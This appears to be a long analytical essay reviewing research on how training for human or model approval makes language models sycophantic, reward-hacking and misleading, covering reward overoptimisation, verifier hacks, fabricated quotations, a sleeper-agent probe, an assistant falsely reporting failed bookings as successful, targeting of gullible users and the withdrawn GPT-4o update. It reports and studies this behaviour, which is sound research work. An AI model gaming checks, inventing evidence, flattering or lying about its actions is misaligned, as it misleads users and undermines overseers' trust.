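Evolutionary biologists have a general equation for this kind of change, which George Price published in the early 1970s. He meant it to apply "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", as Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes him. Let z be any measurable trait and w the factor by which selection multiplies each item. Then

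change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w + average of (w × Δz) / average w

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second covers everything else, including changes in the items themselves (Δz).

In the example, the items are answers, w is exp(r/β), and z is 1 for a convincing error and 0 for anything else. A given answer does not change when it becomes more common, so the second term is zero. At β = 0.2, the covariance term is −6.4 percentage points for the first judge and +20.7 for the second, exactly the changes in the table. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the same identity for RLHF. It also shows that when optimisation is weak, the change is approximately Cov(r, z)/β, so a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with reward.

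Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity and thinks its value lies in separating selection from other causes of change. It can't be used to predict anything about RLHF until somebody measures how a trait and the reward vary together.

Shapira and colleagues measured this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. This increased agreement on questions where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. The covariance therefore predicted the direction of change,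 although the study tested reward models rather than people, and the researchers had instructed a model to write the answers being scored.

Finding that falsehood covaries with reward would not show that the falsehoods themselves raised any ratings. Training could be selecting for a different trait that raises ratings, with falsehood becoming more common only because it tends to occur alongside that trait.

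### Over-optimising a model of the judge

In the example, accuracy rises and then falls as optimisation against the second judge gets stronger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a curve of this shape at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models. The large reward model's score rose at first and later fell, although the score they were optimising generally kept rising.

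With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the stand-in judge's score followed

- best of n samples: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The team chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the decline. A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the score reached at a given distance from the starting policy. It acted like stopping the training early, which suggests that a long run without a penalty resembles a run with a small β.

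In these experiments, the late outputs scored well with the small reward model, but their scores from the judge it was imitating fell. The judge's scores therefore reflected the decline, so the outputs were not convincing errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite the robot hand as a case that their set-up does not capture. They also say they did not expect GPT-3 models to be able to actively manipulate a reward model, and they warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that can.

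More comparisons help with this problem, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K, the permitted KL divergence, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The amount of optimisation that the data can support therefore grows only with log M, and doubling it could mean going from a thousand comparisons to a million. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. As with the robot hand, more comparisons would not correct the judge's blind spots.

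### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study errors made by the judge. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so their judge is a program. It accepts or rejects each answer and never rejects a correct one. Correct answers and the wrong answers it accepts earn the same reward, so the exponential formula would leave the ratio between them unchanged. Strong training would then only filter out the rejected answers.

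A neural network cannot adjust each answer separately, though. An update that makes one answer more likely also affects answers that resemble it, and this can shift the ratio. Let g, h and n be the average directions in which the network's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, convincing errors and rejected answers more likely, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that, under training in infinitely small steps, q grows exactly when

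(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. Convincing errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more there are, the more training reinforces them. The first term, leakage, can have either sign. If correct answers sound more confident than rejected ones, and convincing errors sound more confident still, an update towards confidence helps the convincing errors most. If convincing errors sound less confident than correct answers, the same update works against them.

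In a small simulation, two thirds of the answers were acceptable to the judge at the start, and the researchers varied how many of those were wrong. Acceptance rose in all three cases:

| Accepted answers that were wrong at the start | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|
| 10% | rose throughout |
| 30% | rose, then fell |
| 50% | fell throughout |

Even with the initial share held at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers made correctness fall early, fall late or not fall at all.

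The team then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for that pair, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test questions, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct, down from 30.5%. The setup made this outcome likely, because the team had already taught the model to copy hints, 56% of its accepted answers were wrong before reinforcement learning began, and the training used no KL penalty. The experiment shows how quickly a model can come to rely on a shortcut (each run sampled only 320 answers), but not how often one will be available.

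Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody could have detected the problem from the training record alone, because the answers, verdicts and updates would have been identical if every accepted answer had been right. Detecting it requires outside information. When the team corrected the training using true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers, the model reached 95% correctness.

A judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to the outcome of training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums with decimals, using checkers with deliberate flaws. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, kept mostly correct reasoning and levelled off below its normal accuracy. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to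 nearly zero. The result depended on how often the rewarded behaviour occurred at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. One checker did more damage than another that accepted strictly more wrong answers, because the wrong answers it accepted all fell on the same side of the true value. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, reports the same broad pattern, in which the serious harm comes from false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

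The "python" model had learned to write code it never ran and to invent the output. A user might well call that deceptive, but the checker responded only to the word "python", so training selected for the word and the invented results came with it.

### Reweighting old outputs and finding new ones

The exponential formula multiplies old probabilities, so an output with a probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so what matters is how small it is. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making rare but reachable behaviour more common from discovering behaviour that was out of reach. It argues that discovery needs something beyond reward, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), training may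 need exponentially many steps to reach an answer if the starting model does little better than chance on it.

The skill claim is about how well a model defends a fixed set of wrong answers. Reweighting can explain some improvement. If a model writes a weak defence nine times out of ten and a strong one the tenth time, training can reverse those proportions, and the model will fool judges more often. But none of its defences would be more persuasive than its best existing one. The model has to find new outputs to mislead judges who would have seen through everything it used to write.

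Researchers have looked for such discoveries mostly in tasks with checkable solutions. They compare how often a model succeeds on a single attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate over 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model was more reliable but could solve a narrower range of tasks. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise found that training search agents mostly redistributed probability among strategies they already had.

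Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can also produce solutions the starting model could not. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through its initial training, and its success rate rose whether it had one attempt or 32. After training, the search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen. But even 64 attempts would usually miss a solution that the starting model produces once in a thousand, so training may only have made some of these solutions more common. Reinforcement learning can probably do both, depending on the starting model and the task. None of these experiments measured persuasion.

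### Selection without training

A judge can also select outputs without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a system writes n answers and returns the one that scores highest. The model does not change, so this only reweights its outputs. With the 60/30/10 mix and the second judge's scores, returning the higher-scoring of two answers raises accuracy from 60% to 72%. Accuracy then falls to 65% with four answers and 35% with ten, because there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is a convincing error, which this judge scores highest.

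Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas the exponential formula also uses the size of the gaps between them. If convincing errors scored 0.71 and correct answers 0.70, convincing errors would make up about 15% of outputs after training at β = 0.2, but best of ten would return one 65% of the time. A reward model could rank answers that consistently on such a small difference because it gives the same answer the same score every time, but a human judge could not.

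Developers also select between whole versions of a model, and some use ratings from ordinary users only for this purpose. Suppose version A gives 60% correct answers, 30% obvious errors and 10% convincing errors, as before, while version B gives 55%, 20% and 25%. Even users who judge like the first judge will prefer B, with an average approval of about 0.67 against 0.63 for A. Choosing B makes convincing errors more common, although training on the same users' ratings of individual answers would have made them rarer. This happens because the developer has to take each version's mix of answers as a whole, and B's has fewer obvious errors.

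A single choice between two versions selects only weakly, but repeated choices can add up if each new version starts from the last winner. The exponential formula shows how this works for training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that k rounds at a given β, each penalised only for moving away from the previous round's policy, are equivalent to one round at β/k. Two rounds at β = 0.2 with the second judge would therefore take accuracy from 60% to 68% and then to 45%. In the paper's experiments, the reward-model score matched the derivation, but true performance was significantly better after several rounds than after one strong round, so the equivalence may overstate the harm.

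Users also differ from hired raters in that they judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this strengthens a preference for agreement, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but if they are right, user ratings would favour sycophancy more than independent workers' ratings do, whether developers train on them or only use them to pick a winner.

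## Experiments with paid raters

To measure how training for approval changes a model's errors, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge outputs from before and after the training, on tasks with known answers. The judging took 150 hours. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for what they call unintended sophistry, in which a model gets better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, although nobody set out to teach it that. They reported it in all three set-ups. Other researchers later examined their code and found that, in two of the set-ups, the training had left out most of the text needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

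### Two tasks with known answers

In the first task, a model answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, in which several people with no time limit had determined each correct answer. For each question, Wen's team kept only the correct option and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it.

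The second task was programming. Problems in the APPS dataset have an average of 34 unit tests, each of which runs a program on a given input and checks its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The team first trained them to imitate example solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

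- for questions, a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages
- for questions, a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a prompt to two models and pick the better answer
- for programs, a fixed rule that gave the reward to any program that passed the problem's two simplest unit tests

The rule for programs imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts later correlated with the human judges' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The judges' verdicts correlated less strongly with whether the programs were actually correct (0.49).

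The rewards were used only for training, and people did the final judging. For the question-answering task, the team hired 35 evaluators through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer, could see the passage, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own inputs.

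These judges were probably better than typical crowdworkers, because the team had started with 45 and 20 candidates and dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, cheated or worked carelessly in a practice round. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

| | Change in approval | Error rate of the judges | False positive rate |
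|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general reward. The judges' error rate, which counts every wrong verdict, including rejections of correct outputs, reached 58.5% with the task-specific reward. That is worse than random guessing, even though the judges had the passage in front of them.

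The changes that Wen and colleagues report for the general reward are enough to work out where the extra approval went. Let f be the share of all outputs that are convincing errors, and m the share that are correct but rejected. Then

approval = correctness − m + f

error rate = m + f

Adding the two equations gives a rise in f of (9.4 + 1.8 + 7.4)/2 = 9.3 points, while m fell by 1.9, so nearly all the added approval was for wrong answers. If correctness did not change in the other two set-ups, the same calculation gives a rise in convincing errors of about 11 points for the task-specific reward and 14 points for programs.

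The team measured the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each set-up. This rules out a rise caused only by a change in which questions the model gets wrong. If a model learns to answer the easy questions correctly, its remaining errors will be on hard questions, where judges are easier to fool, so the rate would rise even if the model argued no better than before.

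A few gullible evaluators do not explain the result either. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, although the programming result was barely significant with only ten programmers (p = 0.049). The evaluators also did not try less hard. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

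### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. When asked how the Martians in a story differed from people on Earth, both versions chose the wrong answer, that the Martians were much dirtier. The starting model supported this with quotations about guttural speech and drab dresses, and the evaluator rejected it as nonsense. The trained model produced a quotation in which an Earthman apologises for missing his bath, and another about an untidy apartment. The evaluator accepted the answer and called the evidence convincing, although the first quotation, if anything, suggested that the Earthmen were dirtier.

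The trained model also defended the same option throughout an argument, while the starting model sometimes switched from one option to the other, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained model's faulty reasoning about causes was harder to spot.

In programming, wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied on tests instead. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The evaluators could find the fault in the first program because it was in a clearly separated function, but they accepted the second after it passed all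 their own tests.

The trained model had never encountered the evaluators' tests. It had learned to pass two simple tests per problem, and people tend to write similarly simple tests.

### A comparison with true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every official test. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. Whether optimisation makes errors more convincing therefore depends on what the training rewards.

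For question answering, though, this comparison changed both how correctness was judged and whether arguments were rewarded. The true-correctness reward depended only on which option the model chose, so nothing in training improved the model's arguments. Evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. A closer comparison would reward arguments too, but with a judge who could check them against the passage.

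### The probe that found nothing

The team then tested whether a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, could detect the misleading outputs. Researchers at Anthropic had built one from the difference between a model's activations when it answers a simple question about itself truthfully and when it answers falsely. They had tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. The probe scored 99.3% at separating good code from bad, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

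Wen's team replaced the simple probe with a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result. The network still worked on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. The team concluded that deception that arises on its own may differ inside the model from deception that researchers plant, so detecting one is poor evidence that a method can detect the other.

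The probe may also have failed because there was nothing to find. A sleeper agent has to detect whether the trigger is present, so its activations differ between the good code and the bad. A model that defends right and wrong answers in the same way does not need such a difference. The failed probe is therefore not evidence of intentional deception, but it does not rule it out, because a different probe might have found something.

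### What the training left out

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally wanted to extend the study. They reran the training with the general reward and, as in the original study, the reward rose while accuracy slipped (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). But their trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen's team had published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

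A possible reason is that the code cut every passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no in 86–88% of cases. A policy that answered correctly whenever it had enough information and guessed otherwise would be right only about 56% of the time.

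The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. It therefore could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and could score an answer only by how plausible it sounded. Wen and colleagues list these inputs in an appendix table but do not discuss the missing passage, and they call their training a standard RLHF pipeline.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They used the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not handle texts that long. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose too, so the policy was earning it at least partly by answering correctly.

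The new prompts may also have helped. The reward model is prompted to assess whether the answer is correct, and its prompt describes an automatic check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the story. This check makes inventing quotations a poor strategy, regardless of what else the judge can see.

To separate these changes, the researchers took away the full text again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy dropped back to near chance, which suggests that most of the improvement had come from the text. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the pattern they call reward hacking did not appear even without the text. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The older model or the old prompts may have contributed, but the researchers could not afford the runs needed to find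 out which, as each occupied eight Nvidia A100 chips for about three days.

The original drop in accuracy was only about two points, so its disappearance is weak evidence. It is also weak evidence about persuasion, because a model can stay at 50% accuracy while its arguments for wrong answers become more convincing. Only a new study with human judges could have shown whether that happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one.

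The critics also reran only one of the three set-ups. The task-specific reward model was missing the same passage, so they expected the same problem there. In programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. The critics thought this could explain part of the programming result but doubted that it explained most of it.

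### The original authors' reply

The original authors defended their interpretation, replying that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories can. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters, who lack the time to check a long document for every answer. They had neither instructed the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded deception. They said that intention is a matter of degree and acknowledged that where their study falls is debatable.

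The point about time is partly right, since many raters will not read 5,000 tokens to check one answer. But a rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quoted sentence, which the reward model could not do. In the question-answering set-ups, the reward model therefore had less access to the passage than the people it stood in for. Earlier experiments had also used judges without the full passage, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

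What the training made possible matters more than whether the researchers intended the result. The policy had to choose an answer, usually without enough information, and had no way to indicate this in the required format. The reward model could not penalise a wrong choice, so a true argument and a false one that sounded equally good earned the same reward, as the robot hand's real and fake grasps did. The policy could reliably earn more only by arguing more convincingly for whichever option it had picked.

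A model that nearly always picks the same letter and then invents quotations to support it is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to his liar, because its choice does not depend on the truth.

With the text restored, the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it. The two studies are therefore compatible. Training for approval produces better arguments for wrong answers when neither the policy nor the judge can find out what is true, but it rewards correct answers when both can, at least in the one set-up that anyone has rerun. Real training presumably includes both situations, since some prompts concern facts that the model lacks and the rater cannot look up, but neither study estimates how common such prompts are.

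### What remains of the three claims

The evaluators' verdicts are still good evidence about the models they judged. The critics did not dispute those verdicts, and the evaluators were fooled regardless of errors in the training code.

The results support the composition claim in all three set-ups, since the false positive rate rose by 18 to 24 points on matched questions. They also support the rate claim, because convincing errors became more common among all outputs. But the rate claim is the most sensitive to the missing text. If people had accepted the rerun model's wrong answers as often as in the original study (46.7% before training and 70.2% after), the composition claim would still hold, but the rate claim would fail. Convincing errors would have fallen from 24% to 20% of the model's answers, because it was wrong much less often after training.

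The evidence that training taught the model a new skill at defending wrong answers is strongest in question answering. Each question had only two options, so if the model was wrong both before and after training, it defended the same wrong answer each time. Comparing those defences is close to the ideal test, and evaluators accepted many more of the ones written after training. However, training might only have made the model write more often the kinds of defences it already wrote occasionally. One could check this by sampling many defences from the starting model and showing people the best of them.

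Programs can be wrong in different ways. The reward filtered out programs that failed simple tests, and evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, so this filtering alone would raise the false positive rate. The less readable code looks more like a change in skill, but the limit on program length could also explain it.

The critics object to treating this study as a measurement of how strongly ordinary training with paid annotators leads models to mislead people. They do not deny that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and they note that models trained on feedback from end users have misled people in practice. Their objection is probably right for question answering. It is weaker for the programming result, because the reward used there closely resembled the human judges.

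### When a bias comes with better writing

Raters can also make a trait more common without liking it, if the trait accompanies good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to give two kinds of response about equally often when a prompt contained the words "can you". Some responses were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI" unnecessarily. The others avoided the word but were unhelpful and urged the user to do harmful things.

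GPT-4.1, used in place of a human judge, ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers fitted a reward model to the best and worst response to each prompt, then trained the policy against it. Training raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Returning the best of 16 responses, without further training, raised it to 60%.

People produced similar labels. Twenty workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific judged 1,000 sets of four responses. In 36% of the sets, the response they liked best contained the word and the one they liked least did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%.

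When the judge, GPT-4.1, compared responses with similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself. In Sober's terms, the judge's rankings selected for good responses, and the word was selected only because it appeared in them.

But the reward model did learn to favor the word "AI". In pairs with similar content, it gave the higher score to the version with the word 77% of the time. A comparison records which response won but not why, and in this data the word was a good predictor of winning. Training against the reward model therefore selected partly for the word itself, even though the judge had chosen responses containing it for other reasons.

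This learned preference alone can make other models use the word more often. The researchers trained two other models, in which "AI" had no link to quality, against reward models fitted to the same biased comparisons. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

The word spread even when the reward model was not biased toward it. Four publicly available reward models all scored matched responses higher without the word, but choosing the best of several responses by those scores still made the word more common, because the better responses contained it. When Hahm and colleagues built a policy whose responses were about equally good with and without the word, the word stopped spreading. A slight quality advantage for responses with the word was enough to raise their share from 11% to 33% when the best of 16 was chosen.

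The same selection process amplified nine more consequential traits, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and talk of self-preservation. The countermeasures that limited the word's spread also limited the gain in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the word's share to 59% and 67%, but their policies beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the word appeared in every response and the policy won more than 90% of comparisons. Collecting fresh comparisons over several rounds eventually slowed the word's spread, but also slowed the gain in quality.

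Tampering does not require the model to know that it is in training, although the term suggests scheming. It does require a link between the trait and quality. The researchers deliberately created a very strong link by pairing the word's absence with harmful advice. They leave open whether such links arise naturally.

Falsehoods could spread in the same way if a model's best-written answers also contained the most invention. Some evaluators' comments in the study by Wen and colleagues indicate a worse problem, that the inventions themselves were persuasive. One evaluator said they accepted a wrong answer because of its statistics, which the researchers classify as fabricated. The team did not test the same arguments with only the inventions removed, so the study does not show how much the inventions increased approval.

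## Experiments with users, voters and customers

Unlike paid raters, users judge answers to their own questions, and they often care which answer they get. Someone booking a flight wants to hear that the booking went through, and someone describing a quarrel may want to hear that they were right. Users also see only their own conversation, and they usually react before they can find out whether the advice was good. Voters and customers judge a message by voting or buying, which rewards the message for persuading them whether or not it was accurate.

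A model can also learn more about a user than about an annotator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator grading it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal their opinions and weaknesses as they talk, so a model can learn to treat different users differently.

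### The assistant that lied about bookings

Williams and colleagues trained chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models, so no person judged the responses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the team collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then used these conversations to update the model with an algorithm called KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs of responses. The team repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

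They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected problems, with about 128,000 different openings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and wanted support for giving in. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
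- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- In political conversations, users' questions revealed their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had behaved well in most of the conversations. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed similarly.

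In the booking conversations, simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error and good ones when they thought they had a ticket, so the false belief itself earned the reward. This resembles the hidden CUDA error analysed by Lang and colleagues, except that the assistant misled the user through its own report, which their model leaves out. Every booking failed, so training favoured lying over admitting failure, not over making a real booking. The assistant also learned two less blatant ways to avoid the bad rating. It carried on as if it had never tried to book, or it discouraged the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

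In the therapy and political conversations, the model earned its reward by agreeing with users. A user who wants approval for taking drugs can be pleased without coming to believe anything false, although the model also stopped mentioning the harms. The advice conversations are harder to interpret. The team designed them so that users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and then rated the assistant more highly, a set-up they call unrealistic. The model was rewarded for getting users to act, and leaving out the drawbacks was a way to do that.

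### Targeting a small minority

Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of simulated user. Those whose backgrounds suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while those whose backgrounds suggested independence did not. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The model could also learn to do this from cues other than gullibility, as long as something in the conversation distinguished the two groups.

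Such a small minority is enough because the exponential formula for training with a KL penalty applies to each prompt separately. The best response to one user therefore depends on what that user will reward, not on how many others are like them. If the conversation reveals the kind of user, a smaller minority mainly means that the model needs more data to learn the difference.

A developer could easily miss the result, because 98% of conversations would look fine. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when every user was exploitable. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the starting model's.

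The team tried two countermeasures. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when that data made up to 75% of the total. The team also used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking conversations, this filter stopped the assistant from claiming false successes. But it did not make admitting the error any more rewarding, and the assistant learned to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of booking instead.

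The researchers also let a trained therapy model reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and it quite often expressed willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their own benefit. The researchers interpret the scratchpads mainly as rationalisations of whatever training had rewarded. The reasoning looks like evidence of intentional deception, but they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

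The study used simulated users, so it shows how training on exploitable ratings affects a model but doesn't measure how many real people give such ratings. Its argument requires only that a small minority do. But those people may be harder to identify from a conversation than the simulated users, whose backgrounds were written to differ.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users' ratings helped make an OpenAI model sycophantic in April 2025, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement published after the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the responses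 had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

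User approval influenced the release decision as well as the training. Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the new version because of the users' response.

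This is the clearest public case of user feedback contributing to misleading behaviour in a widely used product, but it is not an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs data or shows whether users rewarded falsehoods. Users may have simply enjoyed the warmth without being misled into believing, for example, that a poor plan was brilliant.

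### Training on real users' reactions

Meta ran a more controlled test, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which responses would receive a heart emoji from users of its Meta AI chatbot. It then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

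The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version trained without the new reward. But its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%, and the share of unsafe responses in safety tests rose from 11.4% to 12.7%. Its tone also became more cheerful. Users often gave a heart to close a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to use the word more often, with the share of responses containing it rising from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished talking.

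Cheerfulness and needless farewells are not false statements. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, so it would have done little to discourage falsehoods, but there is no sign that it favoured them. Han and colleagues did not report factual accuracy for the trained versions. Their result mainly shows that training reinforced whatever accompanied the hearts, including a habit that made conversations worse. Users gave only about one heart per thousand messages, so those who gave them may not have been typical.

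Feedback on another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude.ai, suggests that users can approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline. Such conversations were a small share of the total. The researchers note that the ratings might reflect a weakness of short-term feedback or a lasting wish to defer to the assistant. The finding is a correlation, so it does not show that the users would have liked a less disempowering answer less.

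### How much people prefer agreement

If people generally preferred flattery to correction, almost any training on their choices would produce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether people have this preference, using three collections of human choices between AI responses. They point out that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the situation calls for some resistance, so they had a language model grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

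People made the choices in all three collections, but in different roles. In Chatbot Arena, users compared answers to their own prompts. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. In Community Alignment, annotators were recruited in five countries so that researchers could study differences in values. The table gives, in percentage points, the chance that the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one.

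| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

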